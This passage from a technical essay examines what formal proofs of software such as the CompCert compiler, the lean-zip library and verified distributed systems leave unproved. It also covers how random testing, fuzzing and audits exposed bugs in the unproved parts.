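| Type-checking | The type checker confirms that the types fit together | proved |
| Compilation | Fifteen passes turn the tree into abstract assembly code | proved |
| Expansion | OCaml code replaces pseudo-instructions with real ones | trusted |
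| Printing | OCaml code writes the instructions out as text | trusted |
| Assembling and linking | External tools, such as GCC's, build the executable | trusted |

By the manual's estimate, the proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all optimisations. The main theorem covers the fifteen passes after type-checking and before expansion. These passes go through eight intermediate languages, each a little closer to the machine. Each pass has its own proof, and chaining these proofs gives the main theorem.

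Preprocessing has no proof partly because nobody has a mathematical specification of what it should do. Pre-parsing is needed because C's grammar is ambiguous. The line `a * b;` declares `b` as a pointer if `a` is a type, and otherwise multiplies two numbers. The parser's proof guarantees a tree that fits the grammar, given the pre-parser's decision about whether `a` is a type.

Elaboration removes features that the proved part of the compiler doesn't support. For example, C lets a function declare a "static" variable that keeps its value between calls. The elaborator moves such a variable out of the function and renames it if the name is taken. If it confused two variables, the theorem would still hold, but for a different program from the one the programmer wrote. CompCert has an option that prints the elaborated program as C. The project's overview suggests that someone who verifies source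 code can verify this version instead of the original, to catch errors that elaboration introduced.

At the other end, a pseudo-instruction such as "allocate a stack frame" stands for several real instructions. Another is "copy this many bytes", which the compiler uses for the structure in the example. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain why these stay outside the proof. In CompCert's model, a pointer consists of a block of memory and a position within it. A real processor has a single range of addresses and allocates a frame by subtracting from the stack pointer. It is hard to relate this subtraction to the creation of a block in the model.

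To copy bytes, the OCaml code emits either a few loads and stores or a loop, depending on the size, and these instructions overwrite some registers. The proved part of the compiler relies on a list of the registers each pseudo-instruction may overwrite, which developers have to keep consistent with the OCaml code by hand. Most of the bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé report were in this last part of the compiler, where the OCaml code runs.

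Monniaux and Boulmé also note that whether division must be proved correct depends, oddly, on what implements it. If CompCert uses the processor's division instruction or calls a library routine, the proof assumes that the instruction or routine is correct. But if CompCert expands the division into simpler instructions itself, the developers have to prove the expansion correct. They add that the hardware and the library have probably had more testing than new code inside CompCert.

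The proof also assumes that its formal definition of C agrees with the C standard and with what programmers expect, and that its definition of assembly code agrees with the processor. Leroy considered this perhaps the most delicate issue. To check the definitions, he suggested expert review, testing with executable versions, and proofs that connect them to definitions others have written independently.

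The compiled code also has to work with code from other compilers. Suppose a function takes a 32-bit number in a 64-bit register. The upper half of the register might hold zeros, copies of the sign bit or leftover data, depending on the conventions for the processor and operating system. CompCert's model doesn't describe registers at this level. If CompCert's code relies on the upper half being zero and a caller built with another compiler leaves arbitrary bits there, the program can go wrong without contradicting any theorem.

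### From Coq to OCaml

CompCert's developers wrote the proved passes as functions in Coq's programming language, which let them reason about the code directly. Coq's extractor translates these functions into OCaml, a conventional programming language. The OCaml compiler then compiles the result, together with the hand-written parts, into an ordinary program that runs outside Coq.

Extraction mostly deletes proofs. In Coq, a value of type "a number below 10" consists of a number and a proof that the number is below 10. The extractor keeps the number and drops the proof, which the calculation doesn't use. This is harmless if Coq checked the proof first. But Coq also lets a developer declare that such a value exists and supply it from OCaml. Monniaux and Boulmé show that the developer could then supply 11. OCaml would accept it because the extracted type is just a number, and anything Coq had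 proved from "below 10" could be false in the running program. They found no declaration of this kind in the official CompCert code.

Users therefore have to trust the extractor, the OCaml compiler and OCaml's run-time system. Coq's types can express more than OCaml's, so in places the extractor inserts instructions that turn off OCaml's type checking. In theory, a mistake in the extractor could corrupt CompCert's memory. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that made CompCert produce wrong code. They think a subtle one is unlikely because extraction is a simple, mostly textual process, although few other large projects test the extractor.

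### The register allocator and its checker

Unlike most of the others, one of the fifteen passes has a main algorithm with no proof. CompCert instead checks the algorithm's answer each time.

A program can have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage cells that its instructions work on. The register allocator decides which variable occupies which register at each point, and moves variables to memory when the registers run out. If the program needs the values of two variables at once, the variables interfere and can't share a register. A common method draws a graph with a dot for each variable and a line between any two that interfere, then assigns each dot a colour, which stands for a register, so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Finding such a colouring is NP-complete, so compilers use complicated rules of thumb. Checking one is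 easy, since it only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each line.

In early versions of CompCert's register allocator, proved code built the interference graph and rewrote the program, untrusted OCaml code coloured the graph, and a small proved checker examined the colouring. Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, let untrusted code rewrite the program as well, and used a checker to compare the program before and after allocation. CompCert adopted an allocator based on this method in version 2.0, in June 2013.

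In CompCert's current source code, *Module Allocation* declares to Coq only that an allocator exists and returns either a rewritten function or an error.

1. The allocator proposes a version of the function that uses registers and stack slots instead of variables.
2. The checker pairs each original instruction with its counterpart in the proposal. The operations must be the same and must lead to the same successors. The allocator may add instructions that move a value from one place to another, and it may drop copies and calculations whose results nobody needs.
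3. The checker works backwards through the function and collects equations of the form "variable = register", which must hold at each point for the two versions to agree.
4. At the start of the function, it compares the remaining equations with the places where callers put the arguments.
5. If every test succeeds, CompCert uses the proposal. Otherwise it stops with an error and produces no code.

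Suppose a processor has two registers, R1 and R2, and a function receives x in R1 and must return its result in R1. The function computes a = x + 1, then b = 2 × x, and returns their sum. Here x interferes with a, because x is still needed to compute b after a has been computed, so a proposal that puts both in R1 is bad. It doesn't interfere with b, because computing b is the last use of x. A good proposal therefore puts x and b in R1 and a in R2.

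| Original | Good proposal | Must hold before it | Bad proposal | Must hold before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = x + 1 | R2 = R1 + 1 | x = R1 | R1 = R1 + 1 | impossible |
| b = 2 × x | R1 = 2 × R1 | a = R2, x = R1 | R2 = 2 × R1 | a = R1, x = R1 |
| c = a + b | R1 = R2 + R1 | a = R2, b = R1 | R1 = R1 + R2 | a = R1, b = R2 |
| return c | return R1 | c = R1 | return R1 | c = R1 |

The checker reads the table from the bottom up. To return c correctly, R1 must hold c. The line above puts c there if the registers it adds hold a and b, so those two equations replace the first one. In the good proposal, the process ends with x = R1, which is true because the caller puts x in R1. In the bad proposal, R1 must hold both a and x after the first line. That line overwrites R1 but leaves x unchanged, so the checker can't guarantee x = R1 and rejects the proposal. For x = 5, the bad proposal would have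 returned 18 instead of 16.

Where the program branches, the checker combines the equations from both branches, and in a loop it repeats this until it finds no new equations. It also has to handle overlapping registers. On x86 processors, for example, the 32-bit register EAX is half of the 64-bit register RAX, so writing to one changes the other.

The checker also relies on the theorem's condition about undefined behaviour. Rideau and Leroy give the example of a C function that sets a variable y only if x isn't zero, and later returns y only if x isn't zero. The function is valid, but the checker doesn't compare the two tests. Working backwards, it derives a requirement that y match some register at the start, before y has a value. Enforcing such requirements would reject valid programs, so the checker ignores them for variables that aren't arguments. This is safe because a program that used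 y before setting it would have undefined behaviour, and the theorem doesn't cover such programs.

Rideau and Leroy's checker took 350 lines of code and 900 lines of proof. The proofs for the previous version of these passes took 4,300 lines, and a complete proof including the colouring algorithm would have taken more than 10,000. The checker added about 6% to compilation time. On CompCert's test programs it raised no false alarms, and it found several mistakes in their prototype allocator's new method for moving variables to memory.

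With this design, developers can also replace the allocator without proving anything about the new one. An intern in the Gallium research group at the French institute Inria wrote an experimental allocator that handed part of the problem to a general-purpose optimisation program. The intern had to update the checker for a newer version of CompCert, but the new allocator needed no proof. It produced much faster code for one contrived function. Results on realistic programs were mixed, and compiling the benchmarks took about five minutes instead of two seconds.

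The proof establishes that the checker accepts only correct proposals. It doesn't establish that the allocator ever finds a correct proposal, or that the checker accepts every correct one, so a valid program could fail to compile. Rideau and Leroy found the second of these properties hard even to state precisely, because it depends on which changes an allocator might reasonably make.

The proof also assumes that the allocator always returns the same result for the same input, as every Coq function does. But the allocator is an OCaml program with a few variables that persist between calls, so two calls with the same input might return different results. That would matter only if some part of CompCert made both calls and relied on the results being equal. The current code calls the allocator once for each function it compiles and checks the result. Monniaux and Boulmé consider trouble unlikely,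 but add that it's "not obvious that this cannot happen". They describe a safer Coq interface that allows identical calls to return different results, but it makes the surrounding proofs more laborious.

The allocator and its checker are probably the closest that deployed software comes to a verifier-gated agent. The checker has an easier task than an agent's checker would, because both versions of the function are formal objects inside the computer, so it needs no model of the world. If it refuses a proposal, the only consequence is a failed compilation. The allocator's mistakes are also accidental, since it has no goal that would be served by getting a bad proposal accepted.

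### Moving the boundary outward

CompCert's developers have gradually extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. According to the project's news page, version 2.3 (2014) added a proved parser and version 2.5 (2015) added a proved type checker. Version 3.10 (2021) added a proved treatment of bit-fields (structure members that occupy only a few bits), which unproved code had previously rewritten into simpler operations. The developers have also added features without a proof, such as the optional rewrite in CompCert's *Release 3.12* (2022) that supports some irregular "switch" statements.

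Version 3.17, released in February 2026, mainly fixed bugs and kept CompCert compatible with newer tools. *CompCert 3.17*, the release notes from AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, lists corrections to the elaboration of "switch" statements and to compile-time arithmetic. The errors were all in the unproved front end.

CompCert's original theorem covered only programs compiled in one piece, but programmers usually split large programs into many files, compile each separately and link the results. Version 2.7 (2016) extended the theorem to separate compilation, following the method of Kang, Kim and colleagues in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*. If CompCert compiles each file successfully and the source files link into one C program, then the compiled files also link, and the result behaves as that C program allows. The theorem treats the linking of compiled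 files as an operation on CompCert's abstract assembly code, so users must still trust the real linker. It also requires that CompCert compile every file. In *CompCertM*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2020) relaxed this requirement for an extended version of the compiler that can link C with hand-written assembly code. They verified programs that mix the two against mathematical specifications. Their proofs also concern abstract assembly code, not the bytes of an executable.

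AbsInt sells a tool called Valex that compares the finished executable with the code CompCert produced, so it can catch errors by the external assembler and linker. This is translation validation, as in seL4's binary proof, and it works only for certain processors. Unlike the register allocator's checker, Valex gives no formal guarantee, only what the CompCert manual calls "additional assurance". Users have to trust it to detect mismatches and must configure it correctly, for example by specifying which parts of the program belong in which sections of the file. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.04* (2017) records that Valex itself checked the arguments of two cache-control instructions incorrectly. Still, as with seL4's solvers, an error would go undetected only if two tools failed on the same code.

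*CompCertELF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the external assembler with a proved one. It compiles C files separately into ELF object files, the standard format for compiled code on Linux and many other systems. According to Monniaux and Boulmé, it also includes a proved linker for part of the ELF format, on 32-bit x86 processors. The proof has to connect CompCert's separate blocks of memory with the single range of addresses that a processor uses. The preprocessor, the elaborator, the extractor, the operating system's program loader and the processor remain trusted.

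CakeML compiles a dialect of ML, the language family that includes OCaml. Its proved compiler generates machine code without an external assembler and can compile itself, as lecture slides from the University of Oregon note. The developers use this to produce the compiler's machine code inside the proof assistant, so they don't have to trust an extractor or an OCaml compiler.

Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that generating code directly from a proof assistant is clearly safer than going through OCaml. Direct generation removes a lot of software from the trusted base. But in their view, compilers often make mistakes in describing instructions and calling outside code, and extensive testing catches such mistakes. OCaml has had far more use than a code generator that serves a handful of verification projects.

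In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Andreas Lööw and colleagues extended the CakeML proofs into hardware. They designed a simple processor called Silver and proved that its circuit, as described in the hardware language Verilog, carries out Silver's instructions correctly. Combined with the compiler's proof, this gives theorems that relate a CakeML program to the behaviour of the circuit running it. They applied the method to realistic software, including the compiler itself, and ran the results on an FPGA, a chip that users can configure to act as different circuits. The theorems still assume that the formal definition of Verilog is right, that the vendor's tools configure the chip to match the circuit description, and that the chip and the memory and devices attached to it work. Silver is a proof of concept and not a commercial processor, so this guarantee doesn't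 extend to the ARM and x86 chips that CompCert's users depend on.

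## Random testing of verified programs

CompCert should either reject a C program that is free of undefined behaviour or compile it correctly, and anyone can test whether it does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Over three years, they gave the compilers random C programs generated by Csmith, a tool they wrote at the University of Utah.

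### How Csmith finds errors

A tester usually needs to know the right answer in advance, and nobody knows what a random program thousands of lines long should compute. Csmith's developers avoided this problem with differential testing, which compares several implementations of the same specification:

1. Csmith generates a C program that ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables.
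2. A script compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation levels.
3. The script runs each executable and compares the checksums.
4. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the testers take the majority's answer as right and suspect the compiler in the minority.

The vote would give the wrong answer if most of the compilers made the same mistake, and an error that every compiler shared would go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers agree on a wrong answer. They think this is because most errors occur in passes that work on a compiler's internal representation of the program, which varies a lot between compilers.

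The method also requires each program to have only one correct output. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several results. A program that depended on either could print different checksums under two correct compilers. Most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines comes from avoiding this. Csmith gives variables a value where it declares them, replaces risky arithmetic with functions that check for overflow, and forces array indexes into range. To avoid other hazards, Csmith analyses the code it has generated so far. Suppose it has generated `p +` and is about to add a call to a function that may change `p`. C doesn't specify whether the program reads `p` before or after the call, so Csmith discards the call and tries something else.

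Yang and colleagues tested five open-source compilers, five commercial ones and CompCert, and reported more than 325 errors. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Each commercial compiler did both within a few hours of testing.

Some of the errors exposed by random programs matter in practice, even though those programs look little like the ones people write. GCC's developers marked 25 of the errors as serious enough to block a release. In at least eight cases, programmers working on ordinary applications later ran into the same wrong-code error and reported it independently.

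About a third of the GCC and LLVM errors produced wrong code, and the rest were crashes. Most of the GCC errors were in the middle end, which improves the program before the compiler generates instructions for a particular processor. The most common cause of wrong code was a faulty check on whether an optimisation was safe. For example, one version of LLVM simplified `(x == 0) || (x < -3)` to `x < -3`, which is safe only if 0 is less than −3. LLVM compared the two as unsigned numbers, under which −3 becomes a huge positive number, so the check passed and the simplified test gave the wrong answer for x = 0. A proof of this optimisation would have failed at this check, because it would have to show that the two tests agree for every x.

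### What Csmith found in CompCert

The first wrong-code error that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert involved this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

In C, `1 && x` is 1 if x is non-zero and 0 otherwise. The result is a signed integer even though x is unsigned, so the function compares −1 with either 0 or 1 as signed numbers. Since −1 is less than both, the function should return 1 for every x.

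CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors produced code that returned 0 because it treated the comparison as unsigned. A 32-bit processor stores −1 as 32 ones, which equal 4,294,967,295 in an unsigned comparison. That is greater than 0 or 1, so the comparison is false.

The mistake was in CompCert's unproved front end, which gave the proved passes a program with an unsigned comparison, and they translated it correctly. The same unproved code contained five similar errors. Partly in response to these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proved part of the compiler to include C's rules for converting between integer types.

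Two other errors led CompCert to generate instructions like this one:

```
stwu r1, -44432(r1)
```

On PowerPC, register r1 holds the stack pointer, and this instruction makes room for a function's data by moving the pointer down 44,432 bytes. But the instruction has only 16 bits for the distance, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The assembler rejected the number, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program. An assembler that silently kept the lowest 16 bits would have turned −44,432 into 21,104, moving the pointer up into memory that other functions were using.

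These two errors came from the specification. CompCert's formal description of PowerPC set no limit on the distance, because the developers assumed that the assembler would catch any number that was too large. They were right about the assembler, but the proof could not have exposed the mistake if they had been wrong. Monniaux and Boulmé note that similar errors appeared later in CakeML on MIPS processors and in CompCert itself on 64-bit ARM.

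Yang and colleagues also found a few crashes in CompCert, but none of the middle-end errors they found in every other compiler. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code. The version then under development was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors.

The proof is the most likely explanation for this result. CompCert supported less of C than GCC did, but its simplicity is unlikely to explain the result, since Yang and colleagues found that TCC, a small compiler that does no optimisation beyond single statements, was much buggier than GCC or LLVM. Heavy use doesn't explain it either, since GCC and LLVM had far more users.

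### Later random tests of CompCert

An unverified compiler can also compile Csmith's programs almost without error if its developers keep fixing the bugs Csmith finds. Yang and colleagues compiled a million random programs with successive versions of LLVM. The rate of wrong-code errors peaked at 7.5% in version 2.4 and fell to 0.0002% in version 2.8, after the developers had fixed dozens of the reported errors. Testing new compiler features, or using a different generator, is therefore more informative than rerunning the old tests.

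By version 2.1, CompCert had gained 64-bit integers, a new register allocator and an inliner, which replaces a function call with the body of the function. One of Csmith's developers ran a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, the second time with heavy inlining, and found no wrong code. With their optimisers off, GCC and Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, had only one wrong-code error between them, in GCC, but CompCert generates faster code than either does in that mode. Csmith did find cases in the new 64-bit integer support where CompCert stopped with an internal error.

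*Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (2016) presents a more systematic method. It takes small existing test programs, removes the variable names and fills the gaps in every way that produces a different program. Two versions count as the same if they differ only in what the variables are called. For example, `a = b` and `b = a` are the same program if nothing else distinguishes the two variables, but `a = a` is different. In about three weeks, the method found 29 crashes in CompCert, and the developers confirmed all of them and soon fixed 25. None contradicts CompCert's theorem, which covers only compilations that succeed. In under six months, the same method found 217 errors in GCC and Clang, eight of which produced wrong code.

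Random programs have also exposed a wrong-code error in CompCert-KVX, a research version of CompCert that adds optimisations and supports a processor from the company Kalray. Its test suite compiles programs from Csmith and a newer generator, YARPGen, with both GCC and CompCert-KVX, and compares the results on a simulated processor. Monniaux and Boulmé report that the error was in the unproved code that prints instructions as text. This code printed "and" instead of "nand", which computes the "and" of two numbers and then flips every bit. For 12 and 10, "nand" gives −9, but the compiled program got 8. Unlike the stack-frame errors, this one got past the assembler, because "and" is also a valid instruction. Ordinary testing had missed it because the compiler uses "nand" only for the rare pattern `~(a & b)`. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (2023) describes how developers of CompCert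 extensions combine such tests with proofs.

Testers still find errors easily in unverified compilers. In *FeatureFuzz* (2026), a 72-hour test of GCC and LLVM produced 122 bug reports. Every report describes a failure of the compiler itself, for example a crash or corruption of its own memory, so the reports are comparable to CompCert's crashes but not to its record on generating wrong code.

### Fuzzing an AI-written library

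CompCert is the work of specialists over many years. A more recent test involved lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Its main theorem is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

In a June 2026 talk, the Lean project showed a later version that lets the user set the size limit. Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, described the result in *Lean* as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

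In April 2026 a programmer had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, look for faults in the library, and described the outcome in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer first deleted the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that test software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, for about 19 hours. They covered six parts of the library, including decompression and the unpacking of archives. The agent also used tools that detect invalid memory accesses and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

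In 105,823,818 executions, the agent found no memory fault in the proved code. It found one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. It also found a way to crash lean-zip through its archive parser. The programmer had described the code under test as "purely the verified code", but nobody had ever proved any theorems about the archive parser.

Both faults involve the same step in the parser. A ZIP file records how many bytes each compressed item occupies. The parser had the runtime read that many bytes without first comparing the number with the size of the file. The standard unzip program checks the number first. A 156-byte file could list an item of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this fault to make the program unavailable to its users, which is called denial of service.

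The runtime's own fault appears when the file claims the largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. To hold n bytes of data, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, because it needs 24 for its own records. But a 64-bit sum starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴, so

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23 → 23.

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into that space. Anything that didn't fit overwrote neighbouring memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this fault, and a five-line program unrelated to lean-zip could trigger it. The notes for version 4.29.1, released on 14 April, describe a fix that checks these sums and stops the program with an out-of-memory error if one is too large (Lean, 2026).

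The pattern resembles CompCert's, with one fault in unproved code that handles the input and another in something the proofs assumed. However, the clean result for lean-zip's proved code is weaker evidence for the value of proof than Csmith's result for CompCert. Lean is designed to prevent most memory faults even in code that has no theorems, and the agent, which had not seen the theorems, attributed lean-zip's memory safety to Lean's type system. The tools also checked for crashes and memory errors, so they would have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes without crashing. Csmith compares the results that programs compute, which is what CompCert's theorem is about. lean-zip's main theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker can send any file.

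### What zero failures can show

Statisticians have a simple rule for interpreting a test without failures. Suppose that each run fails with the same probability p, independently of all the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

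When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 100 runs, the limit is about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For the 105,823,818 executions of lean-zip, the limit is about 3 in 100 million.

Even if this figure were valid, it would be a much weaker guarantee than a proof. A service that unpacked a billion files a day could fail on 28 of them and still be within the limit. A theorem covering those files would rule out all such failures, as long as its assumptions held.

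The figure isn't valid, though, because fuzzing doesn't produce independent samples. The agent used AFL++, a fuzzer that makes small changes to a set of example files. When a changed file causes the program to execute new code, AFL++ keeps that file and changes it further. The agent's fuzzers started from 359 files and ran the library almost 300,000 times for each, often on nearly identical files, which provide much less information than unrelated ones. The probability of failure also changes as the fuzzer moves into new parts of the program, so there is no single p to estimate. Finally, the total combines six parts of the library, and each part had only a share of the runs.

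Fuzzers work this way because it finds more errors. The fault in the Lean runtime occurs for only about two dozen of the 2⁶⁴ sizes that a file can declare. If the tester had chosen 100 million sizes at random, the chance of hitting one of these would have been less than one in a billion. The experiment found the fault anyway, presumably because fuzzers and people who write attack files both tend to try extreme values. This tendency also makes it impossible to estimate a failure rate from the successful runs. Such a rate would reveal little about security anyway, since an attacker who knows about a fault can trigger it every time.

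The rule of three fits Csmith better, because Csmith builds each program from fresh random choices. A million programs without a wrong-code error support an upper limit of about three errors per million, but only for programs like those Csmith generates. Even a million programs do little to distinguish good compilers from each other. GCC, with one error in the later tests, and CompCert, with none, could have the same underlying error rate. We can't apply the rule to the six CPU-years of testing in 2011, because Yang and colleagues reported the processor time but not the number of programs.

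### What Csmith could not reach

In 2011 Csmith could not generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation. It also ignored some less common features of C, such as functions that take a variable number of arguments. However many programs Csmith generated, they could miss an error in how a compiler handles any of these. CompCert had at least one such error. Its unproved printing code put the arguments of certain "fused multiply-add" instructions in the wrong order. These instructions multiply two floating-point numbers and add a third. Monniaux and Boulmé explain that CompCert uses the affected instructions only when a programmer asks for them explicitly, which Csmith never does.

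Yang and colleagues also measured how much of a compiler's code their programs exercised. GCC's standard test suite executed 75.13% of the lines they measured, and adding 10,000 random programs raised this only to 75.58%. Csmith had still found many errors that the test suite missed, so Yang and colleagues suspected that counting lines was too crude a measure. An error may depend on an unusual combination of values or on the path execution takes through code that other tests have already run.

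*Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) observes that any generator eventually stops finding new errors in a given compiler, even when errors remain, because the generator's biases keep it away from parts of the compiler. After Csmith had almost stopped finding errors in GCC and LLVM, other generators found many more. YARPGen found 83 in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler, although it generated only programs without loops.

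For CompCert, these gaps matter most outside the proved passes. The theorem covers recursion and floating-point arithmetic whether or not a generator produces them, but users have to rely on testing and careful reading for the unproved code and for the formal descriptions of C and the processor. Neither the theorem nor Csmith gives any assurance about programs with undefined behaviour.

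## Audits of the code around verified cores

An audit can reach unproved code that Csmith's programs never exercise. Researchers have published two detailed audits of the code around verified cores, one covering three distributed systems and the other covering CompCert.

### Three systems and sixteen bugs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) audited IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system spreads its work over several servers that exchange messages. IronFleet and Verdi keep the same data on every server, so the service survives if some crash. Their servers agree on the order of clients' requests by following published protocols, MultiPaxos in IronFleet and Raft in Verdi. Chapar stores values under keys and lets the data on its servers differ temporarily, but it is designed to provide causal consistency,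 which means nobody sees an update without the earlier updates it depends on.

IronFleet uses Dafny, a language whose verifier relies on the SMT solver Z3. Verdi and Chapar, like CompCert, combine code extracted from Coq with handwritten OCaml. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each have a shim layer, unproved code that connects the verified core to the network, the disk or the operating system.

The audit took more than eight months. Fonseca and colleagues read the source code, specifications and documentation, looked for assumptions, and turned each doubtful one into a hypothesis about a bug. They tested each hypothesis by running the system while a fuzzer disturbed its network and file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also looked for bugs known from unverified systems. They reported the problems to the developers, who confirmed them all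 but disputed whether one was a bug. The table shows where the 16 bugs were. Its last column concerns PK, a set of testing tools that Fonseca and colleagues built afterwards.

| Location | Bugs | Systems | Detected by PK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, communication | 5 | Verdi, Chapar | 5 |
| Shim layer, disk and recovery | 3 | Verdi | 3 |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | Verdi | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet | 2 |
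| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet, Chapar | 1 |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for mistakes in how the proved code carries out its protocols and found none. Later accounts sometimes get the location of the bugs wrong. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) says they were in the systems' "formal specifications and proofs", but only two concerned specifications and none was in a proof.

### A partial read and a duplicated packet

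Verdi's clients sent requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins. The server read these requests with `recv`, an operating-system function that returns whatever bytes have arrived so far. Verdi's shim layer assumed that a single call would return a whole request.

Suppose a client sends the request `PUT colour turquoise`, in a simplified format, and the network delivers it in two pieces. The first call to `recv` returns only `PUT colour`. The server tries to decode this as a complete request, finds no value to store, and crashes. Buffering the incoming bytes until the request is complete fixes the bug.

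This crash doesn't contradict Verdi's theorem about Raft, because in the model a request arrives in a single step. The model has no state in which only part of a request has arrived, so no proof about it could have exposed the mistake. Ordinary tests can easily miss it too, since short requests on a fast local network usually arrive in one piece.

In Chapar, each server has its own copy of the data and sends its clients' updates to the other servers. Each update carries a record of the earlier updates it depends on, and a server applies it only after applying those. Fonseca and colleagues broke causal consistency with three clients on three servers. Client A sets `key` to "NA" and then to "Request". Client B reads "Request" and responds by setting `key-effect` to "Reply". The table shows how the copy on client C's server changes.

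| Update that arrives | `key` | `key-effect` |
|---|---|---|
| A sets `key` to "NA" | NA | empty |
| A sets `key` to "Request" | Request | empty |
| B sets `key-effect` to "Reply" | Request | Reply |
| The network delivers A's first update again | NA | Reply |

The server accepts the repeated packet because everything that update depends on is already in place, as it always is for an old update. Client C can now read the reply but not the request that prompted it, which violates causal consistency.

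Chapar's algorithms explicitly assume a reliable network, but its unproved shim layer violated that assumption by sending updates over UDP, which can lose, repeat and reorder packets. If a single packet was lost, later updates that depended on it waited forever. The developers replied that causal consistency holds as long as the network has the properties stated in their formal model. They suggested several fixes, such as replacing UDP or adding acknowledgements.

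### The other errors in the shim layers

Two more communication bugs let clients damage data. Verdi separated commands with line breaks but didn't check whether a client's own text contained any, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. The server then sent two responses where the client expected one, so later responses were matched to the wrong requests. In Chapar, a message too large for a UDP packet failed to send, but OCaml's library kept the first part of it in a buffer. Later messages could combine with this fragment to form a valid packet whose contents no client had sent. OCaml's documentation didn't mention this behaviour, and OCaml's developers confirmed the problem.

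The three disk bugs arose because Verdi's shim layer assumed that disk operations either succeed completely or don't happen at all. To recover from a crash, a Verdi server reads a snapshot of its state and a log of the events since then. The server replaced its snapshot after every 1,000 events, but it discarded the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. A crash while writing a log entry left an incomplete entry that made the server crash again at every restart. The third bug was in the recovery code, which treated any failure to open the snapshot file as a sign that no snapshot existed. If the operating system had briefly run out of memory or file handles, the server started without its older data and gave wrong answers without warning.

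The resource bugs appeared when a server fell behind and asked the leader, the server that coordinates the others, for the requests it had missed. After about 200 missed requests, the leader's reply overflowed the lagging server's buffer and crashed that server. After about 2,500, the reply exceeded the maximum size of a UDP packet, and the leader stopped answering clients.

After a lagging server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leader itself crashed, this time in code generated from proved Coq code. A function that lists the missing requests calls itself once for each one, and every unfinished call uses some of the stack, a limited area of memory. The function would have returned the right list, but the proof didn't cover how much stack it would need. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug because the OCaml runtime supplies the stack. That distinction would not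 matter to users, because one lagging server could crash each new leader in turn and bring down the whole service.

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made a server crash or hang. Neither Verdi's nor Chapar's developers had set out to prove that their servers keep responding, so most of these failures concern a property that no theorem covered. IronFleet had no shim-layer bugs. It has the fewest unproved components of the three, and its proof covers some things the other two left to the shim layer, including that every message fits in a UDP packet.

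### Specifications and tools

A client that gets no answer usually sends its request again, because the first copy may have been lost. If the request is "add 1 to the counter" and both copies arrive, the server should add 1 only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server to disable duplicate detection, and the altered program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of IronFleet's example program, a counter, and proved in Dafny that the combined specification allowed a single request to take the counter to any value.

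IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification lacks this guarantee but did not consider it a bug. They had known about the omission, they thought an application could remove duplicates itself, and their definition of correct behaviour didn't include the guarantee. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. By their count, the audit found 15 bugs. Still, the disagreement shows that users could read the theorem and wrongly expect a guarantee that the developers never meant to give.

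The other specification bug was in an example program that Chapar's tools were supposed to check. The program reads a post announcing a new photo and should then confirm that the photo is there. Instead, it checked again that the post was there, which could never fail.

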